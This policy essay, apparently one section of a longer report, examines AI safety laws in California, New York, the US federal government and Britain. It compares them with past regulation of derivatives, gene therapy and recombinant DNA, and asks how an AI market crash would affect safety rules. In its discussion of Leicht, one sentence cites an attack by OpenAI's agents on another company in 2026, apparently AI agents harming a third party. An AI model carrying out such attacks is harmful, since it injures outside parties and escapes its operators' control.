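New York kept its shorter general deadline but dropped the ban and cut the maximum penalty by 90%. Hochul presented the law as building on California's, so the compromise that followed Newsom's veto became a model for New York. This supports the claim that a defeat can weaken later bills, but it doesn't show that insults were responsible, since Newsom had given reasons for his veto and his expert group had also recommended more transparency.

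Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* calls SB 53 "very relaxed" because developers write their own safety standards and can change them. It reports that OpenAI released a programming model, GPT-5.3 Codex, even though the company's own testing had found the safeguards inadequate for some internal risks. Holly Elmore of PauseAI asked California's attorney general to investigate. OpenAI said it had complied with the law. Although the law is weak, it made the accusation possible by requiring companies to publish safety plans that critics can check.

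Both laws passed during the backlash, and New York's governor signed hers about a week after Trump ordered officials to fight state AI laws. The later federal bills were stricter in some ways. The June 2026 draft defined catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does, by more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, but it proposed penalties of up to $1 million a day. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act as drawn from that draft. The act would also require outside audits, which California had dropped the year before.

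If weak regulation of frontier AI led to weak regulation of other subjects, California's child-safety laws should have been affected. The evidence is mixed. In October 2025, two weeks after he signed SB 53, Newsom signed a law requiring companion chatbots to have protections for minors. He vetoed a stricter bill the same day because he thought it might stop children from using chatbots altogether. Opponents of that bill may have called it obstruction, but Newsom objected to its wording.

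### Do attacks on evaluators hurt other auditors?

Auditors who check hiring software for bias and testers who check frontier models for hacking ability both depend on legislators' trust in outside examiners. Opponents who described METR as a front for activists could in principle harm both groups by weakening that trust.

So far the dates don't support the claim that dismissing safety proposals weakens other regulation. California removed audits from SB 53 in 2025 and Colorado dropped its bias audits in May 2026, both before the worst attacks on METR in September 2026. Some later evidence points the other way. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the FRONTIER Act, as wanting "independent evaluation" of the most advanced models. Trahan still supported the bill in November,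 after the attacks, and wanted to protect stricter state laws. The White House accord that followed the attacks also included outside evaluation.

Legislators could still lose trust gradually. If the House's next draft dropped audits and its sponsors cited METR's ties to Anthropic, that would be good evidence of damage to frontier testing. Showing that the damage extends to other regulation would also require examples of legislators citing METR as a reason to reject audits of hiring or credit software.

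### Promises and secret rules

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order establishing federal reviews of new frontier models. Dispatches describes a compulsory 30-day wait before release, but Roll Call reports that the reviews are voluntary.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, although the June order had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

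These restrictions are strong evidence that a government which mocks safety rules may still restrict AI companies. They also give opponents of licensing a reason to reconsider. A licensing statute would normally specify the tests, the time officials had to decide and the appeal process. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. A company that had fought a public rule as obstruction could now face a delay without knowing how to end it.

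Another weakness of voluntary promises is that a customer who dislikes one company's promise can go to a competitor that hasn't made it, as Anthropic found in February. According to Dispatches, Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for domestic surveillance or for weapons beyond human control. The Trump administration declared the company a threat to the supply chain and barred it from government contracts, and rivals quickly offered their own models. A privacy law would have bound all of these companies.

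It is harder to show that promises replaced laws. The FRONTIER Act was already waiting for a vote when Trump and the AI companies signed their accord at the end of September, and Trahan afterwards asked for stronger protection of state laws. Better evidence would be a legislator who withdrew a bill and cited the accord as the reason.

Britain may be an example, though the promises there would come from governments. On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham, the prime minister, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, says Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Ministers used very different language in 2025, when they renamed their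 safety institute.

But a compact might bind nobody, and Burnham suggested that international principles should come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had asked for in September. Waiting for other countries may produce a better law, since a British rule can't stop a company from training a model elsewhere. But waiting also gives ministers a respectable reason to do nothing at home, so setting a date for the bill would make the plan more convincing.

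### Do ambitious demands help modest rules?

Some campaigners believe that demands for a pause help other regulation by making disclosure requirements look reasonable. Researchers who study protest call this a positive radical flank effect. California's experience seems to fit, because the state rejected a strict bill, SB 1047, and then accepted a mild one, SB 53. But it fits the opposite effect equally well, since legislators might have passed a stronger law in 2025 without the fight over SB 1047.

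*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about the climate. Participants supported a moderate group more when they also read about a radical one. Radical tactics, such as damaging property, produced this effect, but a radical agenda alone did not. This weakens the theory as it applies to AI, because most people who ask for a pause combine an ambitious demand with peaceful methods.

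An older experiment suggests that retreating from a large request may work better than merely contrasting it with a smaller one. Cialdini and colleagues (1975), in *Reciprocal Concessions Procedure for Inducing Compliance*, asked students to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for an afternoon. When this was the first request, 17% agreed. Half agreed if they had just refused a much larger request, to counsel young offenders every week for at least two years. When the researchers only described the larger task before asking about the zoo, 25% agreed. People seem to have responded mainly to the concession. Scott Wiener, who sponsored both Californian bills, made this kind of concession, but a senator who proposes a disclosure bill concedes nothing if it was someone else who demanded a worldwide pause.

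Neither experiment involved legislators, who have to consider donors and voters, so the results may not apply to them. Researchers could test both theories on AI regulation with one survey of state legislators. Everyone would judge the same two bills, one requiring frontier developers to publish safety plans and the other requiring bias audits of hiring software. Beforehand, one random group would read a proposal for a pause, a second would read the proposal and an attack on its supporters as doomers, and a third would read neither. If the first group supported the bills more than the third did, ambitious demands would be increasing support for modest rules. If the second group supported the bias audits less than the first did, the attack would be reducing support for regulation unrelated to a pause.

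## What happens to cautious regulation when a boom ends?

The AI boom had not ended by December 2026, but people on several sides of the dispute were already planning for a crash. Some safety advocates feared that a crash would discredit them, and others hoped it would let them restrain AI companies. Earlier disputes about derivatives, gene therapy and recombinant DNA provide some evidence about which outcome is more likely.

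### Over-the-counter derivatives

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of wheat. People can use derivatives to bet on a price or, as a farmer might, to lock one in. Some derivatives trade on exchanges, while others, called over-the-counter derivatives, are private deals. In 1993 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), an American regulator, exempted many of these private deals from most of its rules.

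Brooksley Born, who became the CFTC's chair in 1996, wanted to reconsider that decision. In May 1998 the agency published a list of questions for public comment. *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998) noted that the face value of some common contracts had grown by 154% in two and a half years, and that government auditors had found 360 substantial losses among users of derivatives. The agency asked whether it should change its rules on matters such as capital, record-keeping and reporting. It had "no preconceived result in mind" and invited evidence for loosening its rules as well as for tightening them. It promised to seek comment again before adopting any new restriction, and said that restrictions would not apply retroactively. The document imposed no requirements on anyone, which made it milder than even a disclosure law.

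Other officials had tried to stop Born from publishing her questions about derivatives. POGO's *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives*, by a group that investigates government misconduct, describes handwritten notes from a meeting that April. According to the notes, Robert Rubin, the Treasury Secretary, said the financial community was "petrified", and Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, worried that the business would move to London. Public Citizen repeats a story that Lawrence Summers, Rubin's deputy, telephoned Born to say that 13 bankers in his office expected her to cause the worst financial crisis since the Second World War. On the day she published the questions, Rubin, Greenspan and the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission announced "grave concerns".

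They also had a real argument, which Summers set out in *Treasury Deputy Secretary Lawrence H. Summers Testimony Before the Senate Committee*. The law required futures, a type of derivative, to trade on exchanges, and the CFTC had no power to exempt futures based on certain securities. If the agency claimed authority over private contracts because they were futures, a court might rule some existing contracts illegal and unenforceable. Summers added that the parties were mostly sophisticated institutions that could protect themselves, and that people who wanted more rules should have to show they were needed.

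The legal objection was sound, but Congress could have met it by protecting existing contracts while the CFTC continued its study. The Treasury's proposal offered some such protection but also barred the agency from making new rules. Summers's evidence that business was leaving the country was mostly hearsay, such as a claim that a software company was "said to have decided" to work in Britain. Sarah Rosen, a White House adviser, saw the weakness at the time and wrote in an email, which POGO quotes, that "by this argument, we could never discuss possible regulation of any market".

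That September, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed. Born (2011) writes in *Deregulation* that the fund had built up derivatives with a face value of $1.25 trillion on less than $5 billion of capital, and that fourteen of its trading partners had to rescue it. Congress nevertheless barred the CFTC from acting for six months. In December 2000, Congress removed most over-the-counter derivatives from the agency's authority and overrode state gambling laws that might have applied to them. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act (P.L. 106-554)*, calls the law the most sweeping change to derivatives regulation since 1974.

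The face value of these contracts worldwide rose from $95.2 trillion at the end of 2000 to $672.6 trillion in June 2008. Face value greatly overstates the money at risk, but some companies had taken on more risk than they could bear. The insurer AIG had sold credit default swaps, which work much like insurance, promising to cover losses on $79 billion of risky mortgage securities. It had set aside no reserves to pay. The American government eventually committed more than $180 billion to rescuing it.

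The official inquiry, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, called the 2000 law "a key turning point in the march toward the financial crisis". Born was one of its members, so its verdict wasn't independent of her. Four of the other nine members dissented. Three of them, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, argued in a joint statement, *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, that unregulated derivatives were too simple an explanation on their own, and that the majority had blamed nearly everything that went wrong. The majority itself found that regulators already had ample power to stop much of the reckless lending and didn't use it. Derivatives therefore probably made the crisis worse, but it is much less certain that Born could have prevented it. Capital requirements for swaps would have helped with AIG, but in 1998 her agency had only asked about them.

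Congress regulated the over-the-counter derivatives market in July 2010 as part of the Dodd-Frank Act, twelve years after Born's questions. That month Gensler (2010), in *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler Before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission*, described the coming law as the market's first comprehensive regulation. The argument over regulation continued even after the financial crisis. Michel (2015), in *Fixing the Dodd–Frank Derivatives Mess*, a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, called on Congress to repeal the act's derivatives provisions.

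### Gene therapy

Gene therapy treats disease by putting genetic material into a patient's cells, often with a modified virus. The first approved American trial began in 1990, and many others soon followed. In December 1995 a panel led by Stuart Orkin and Arno Motulsky reported to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research. The panel found that no trial had yet clearly shown that the treatment worked, and that researchers and their sponsors had oversold their results. It proposed more basic research and better-designed trials.

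Harold Varmus, the NIH director, had commissioned the report and shared many of its concerns. But he also thought the government was reviewing trials twice. An NIH committee debated new kinds of trial in public, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then examined them. In 1996 Varmus proposed abolishing the committee. After objections he kept it, but in 1997 it lost its power to approve trials. His complaint about duplication was fair, and it was about the committee's work rather than its supporters' motives.

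In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with an inherited liver disorder, joined a safety trial at the University of Pennsylvania. He was managing his illness with drugs and a strict diet, and the researchers did not expect the trial to cure him. He died four days after they gave him a modified cold virus. The FDA stopped the university's gene therapy trials in January 2000 and concluded that the researchers had failed to report some earlier patients' side effects properly. When the NIH checked other trials that used this kind of virus, it learned of 691 serious adverse events. Researchers had reported only 39 of them as promptly as its rules required. Many of the patients were already very ill, so the treatment didn't necessarily cause all these events. In March 2000 the government announced closer monitoring of trials.

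The committee approved this trial in 1995, before it lost its power, so that loss is a weak explanation for the death. The clearer failure was that hardly anyone enforced the duty to report incidents. A legislature that requires AI companies to report incidents could repeat the mistake if it gives no agency the staff to check that they do.

The tighter oversight that followed Gelsinger's death did not permanently hold back gene therapy. The field suffered another setback in 2002, when children in a French trial began to develop leukaemia, but research continued, and the FDA approved its first gene therapy for an inherited disease in 2017. In 2019 the NIH ended its committee's role in reviewing gene therapy trials, again because it duplicated the FDA's work.

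### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some feared they might create a new disease. In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists to postpone certain experiments. The following February, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the pause with precautions that depended on each experiment's risk. The NIH turned their plan into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines required specially sealed laboratories or weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the lab for riskier experiments, and banned a few experiments.

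The proposal drew criticism from both directions. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, had signed Berg's letter but came to think the alarm was foolish. Other critics thought scientists were going too easy on themselves. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard University, halted the riskier experiments for several months until a panel of residents recommended letting them proceed with extra safeguards. Congress considered several bills, but many scientists lobbied against them and none became law.

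The feared epidemics never came. To test the danger directly, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin at the NIH put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and found that the bacteria were far less able to infect mice than the virus itself. The NIH began to relax its guidelines substantially in 1979, and within a few years most experiments needed only ordinary laboratory precautions.

Historians disagree about why the rules loosened. Susan Wright argues in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that, along with the evidence, commercial competition and the wish to avoid legislation played a part, and that scientists had narrowed the discussion to epidemics, leaving out other hazards. Berg later defended Asilomar as a way to let research continue with the public's trust. These accounts are compatible, since scientists with a strong interest in looser rules may still have been right about the risk.

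People who think AI safety rules are alarmist can fairly cite recombinant DNA as a case in which scientists overestimated a danger. But the case also counts against opponents' claim that early rules only ever grow, because the NIH relaxed its guidelines as evidence came in, much as Collingridge recommended when he argued for corrigibility. This was easier because the guidelines were conditions on government grants, which the NIH could revise without an act of Congress. An AI statute would be harder to change, and most frontier developers don't depend on government grants.

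### What can three cases support?

Rules changed in all three fields, but the end of a boom was not always the reason.

| Case | What happened to the boom | Serious harm | What happened to the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-the-counter derivatives | It ended in the crash of 2008 | A financial crisis | Congress tightened them in 2010 |
| Gene therapy | Expectations fell after early disappointments | One death in 1999, then leukaemia in a later trial | Officials tightened them in 2000 and simplified them in 2019 |
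| Recombinant DNA | A commercial boom was just beginning | None known | The NIH loosened them from 1979 |

In these cases, the rules followed evidence of harm more closely than they followed investment. The dot-com crash fits this pattern. Congress deregulated derivatives in December 2000, nine months after technology shares began to collapse. When legislators responded to the crash in 2002, they mainly tightened the rules on company accounts, because investors had lost large sums to accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The new rules protected investors and did not require safety tests for websites.

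Three famous cases can't establish a general law, however. Born is well known because a disaster followed. If the derivatives market had grown quietly for another thirty years, few people would remember her questions or use them as an example. Other officials have surely proposed rules that were never adopted and turned out to be unnecessary. The cases also differ in who made the rules and how quickly the harm became visible.

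These cases still disprove some sweeping claims. Recombinant DNA shows that a strict early rule can be temporary, and derivatives show that officials can reject a mild proposal as dangerous and later regret it. Bill Clinton, who signed the 2000 law, said in 2010 that he had been wrong to follow his advisers on derivatives. To estimate how often caution proves right, a researcher would have to list every safety proposal made during a set of earlier booms before checking how each turned out, and then count the results.

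### Who would get the blame for an AI crash?

A crash could hurt safety advocates even if they were right about the technology. Leicht points out in *Bubble Politics* that nobody can invest in AI progress as such. Investors buy shares in particular companies, and many of these bets conflict. For example, most of the profit may go to the companies that develop AI models or to those that build products on them, but share prices can assume that both will succeed. As it becomes clearer which bets have failed, prices could fall sharply while models keep improving. A fall could also frighten politicians, and because AI companies depend on political support, the politicians' doubts would then frighten more investors.

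Most experts on frontier AI policy have earned their standing by saying that AI would advance faster than officials expected. Leicht fears that officials would see a crash as proof that these experts were wrong, and as another reason to dismiss warnings about catastrophe, which depend on AI becoming very capable. He expects a crash to also hurt the credibility of policies that promote AI, and to help populists who want to punish the whole industry.

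Leicht wrote after the disappointing release of GPT-5 in August 2025, which was a small test of his theory. Officials had begun asking him what the failure meant for AI, and David Sacks declared that the doomers had been wrong. But Governor Newsom signed SB 53 the following month, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December, so the damage to safety advocates' reputation evidently didn't stop either law. A market crash would be a much bigger shock, but advocates can now point to an attack by OpenAI's agents on another company in 2026, as well as to forecasts.

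Leicht's advice is less convincing than his diagnosis. He tells advocates whose past claims look bad after a crash to hide for a while and avoid reminding people of them. But he also warns that officials keep old memos and will check them. If they do, silence won't help much, and an advocate who had separated predictions about AI's abilities from predictions about share prices could point to the record. Leicht thinks such distinctions sound pedantic in a crisis, which may be true if advocates haven't made them publicly before then.

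The more hopeful view is that people would blame the companies and their lenders. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026), a March report from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy group, recommends that Congress prepare reforms now. It cites J.P. Morgan analysts' estimate that the industry would need $650 billion of revenue a year to justify $5 trillion of investment over five years. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of about $17 billion in 2025. By July 2026 this had reached a yearly rate of $100 billion, still far below the analysts' figure.

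Ramzanali distinguishes a crash confined to the technology industry from one that spreads through the economy, as in 2008. He worries most about how companies finance their data centres. A chipmaker may invest in an AI company that spends the money on the chipmaker's products. If the AI company fails, the chipmaker loses a customer as well as its investment. Meta used a separate legal entity to borrow for a $27 billion data centre in Louisiana, which kept the debt off Meta's balance sheet. Pension funds and insurers supply some of the money for private loans like this. Investors also trade credit default swaps, the kind of contract that ruined AIG, on companies that rent out computing power.

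His main cautionary example is the Dodd-Frank Act. He argues that Congress wrote it in a hurry after the 2008 financial crisis, and that the largest banks are now bigger than they were before. He therefore proposes reforms in advance, including a ban on circular investments, separate ownership of AI models and data centres, stronger unemployment insurance and a new digital regulator. None of his eight main proposals would require developers to test models for dangerous abilities, though he does say that Congress should also plan for other AI crises, such as terrorists using AI to design biological weapons. His list fits what happened after the dot-com crash and the 2008 crisis, when legislators concentrated on the practices that had lost people money.

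Some campaigners hope to win more than that. *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, a post on a forum popular with safety advocates, predicts that a crash would leave AI companies short of money and turn journalists and the public against them. It proposes funding experienced organisers outside the safety movement, who could unite groups with other complaints about AI. The writer concedes that people would "dismiss and ridicule" anyone who still talked about the risks of powerful AI. Leicht expects the same ridicule, but he sees the public anger that the writer wants to organise as a threat to sensible policy.

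A reader of the post objected that only investors, who are used to losing money, would be outraged. This was a reasonable guess about private investors, but more people now have savings at stake. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* cites a Gallup survey in which 62% of Americans said they owned shares. The Regulatory Review's *Preparing for the AI Bubble* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both filed to sell shares to the public in June 2026. Wider ownership would make more people angry after a crash, but it would also give them a reason to want the companies to recover. Opponents of testing could then say that a new rule would hurt these people's pensions.

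Companies might blame regulation for the crash itself, particularly if the crash followed a law that slowed AI development or a wave of bans on data centres. After the 2008 crash, critics similarly blamed a law that encouraged banks to lend in poor neighbourhoods. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the law was not a significant factor, and that loans made under it were half as likely to default as comparable loans from independent lenders. Officials also have their own reputations to protect. After the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed in 1998, a White House economist suggested in a memo quoted by POGO that officials emphasise that innovation had outgrown the old rules, which he called "a convenient argument because it absolves us of regulating badly".

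Born's reputation rose after 2008 because she had asked about the market that failed. A financial crash would similarly vindicate people who had warned about AI companies' debts. It would not confirm a warning that AI might escape human control, and it might damage the reputation of the person who gave that warning if officials had heard it mainly as a prediction of enormous growth. Ramzanali's assumption about blame is therefore more plausible for financial reform, and Leicht's for rules against catastrophe. The campaigner's plan depends on anger about a financial crash producing support for rules against catastrophe, and none of the earlier cases shows that happening.

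### A financial crash and a technical slowdown

The effect on regulation depends largely on whether AI keeps improving. A financial crash is a large fall in the value of AI companies or in the money available to them. A technical slowdown means that new models gain abilities more slowly than before. Either can happen without the other, and they have different consequences for safety.

| | Models keep improving quickly | Progress slows sharply |
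|---|---|---|
| Investment holds up | Dangers may grow, but companies can afford tests | Companies live off existing products, and rules for stronger models apply less often |
| Investment collapses | Dangers may grow while companies cut costs and officials lose interest | Warnings about future models look foolish, but existing models can still cause harm |

A crash would not necessarily stop progress, because companies would still have the chips they had bought. If demand fell, the price of computing power would fall, and the remaining researchers could run more experiments for the same money. The campaigner accepted this point when another reader raised it, and worried that cheap computing power would help researchers invent better methods. The effect might not last long. According to the Bulletin, AI chips usually lose their economic value within a few years, whereas the fibre-optic cables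 left over from the dot-com boom stayed useful for decades.

A slowdown need not cause a crash either. Suppose an AI company takes in $50 billion a year, spends $20 billion running its models for customers and $40 billion developing new ones, and so loses $10 billion. If bigger models stopped being much better, it could cut development to $10 billion and make a profit of $20 billion, but only if customers kept paying. Rivals would have time to catch up and might force prices down, and shareholders who had paid for rapid growth might sell anyway.

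A market downturn and a slowdown in AI progress can also make each other worse. Disappointing models could scare off investors, which would leave less money for research and lead to more disappointing models. But observers should check each link separately. A rise or fall in Nvidia's share price doesn't show whether models have become more or less capable. Researchers can measure capabilities directly, such as the newest model's ability to attack a computer network.

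Safety would probably suffer most if the boom ended in a crash but AI progress continued. Ramzanali expects struggling companies to lay off workers and cut research that doesn't earn money, which could easily include safety research. Legislators might assume that the danger had passed with the boom. A failing company could also sell the weights of a powerful model to raise cash, and the buyer might have weaker security.

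Some existing rules are badly suited to the end of a boom. The main duties in California's SB 53 apply only to frontier developers with large revenues, so a small company that bought one of their models cheaply might not have to meet them. SB 1047's $100 million threshold would have depended on the price of computing power. If a glut halved that price, a training run that had cost $150 million would cost $75 million and fall outside the law, though the model would be just as dangerous.

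A rule that takes effect when tests find a dangerous ability would avoid both problems. It wouldn't depend on share prices, and if progress stalled before any model reached the trigger, developers would pay for little beyond the tests. Legislators would have another chance to regulate if the government rescued AI companies. Ramzanali opposes bailouts but says the public should get something in return for any help, such as shares in the companies. Congress could also require outside testing as a condition of the money, and a company that needed the money to survive would find it hard to call the tests an obstruction.
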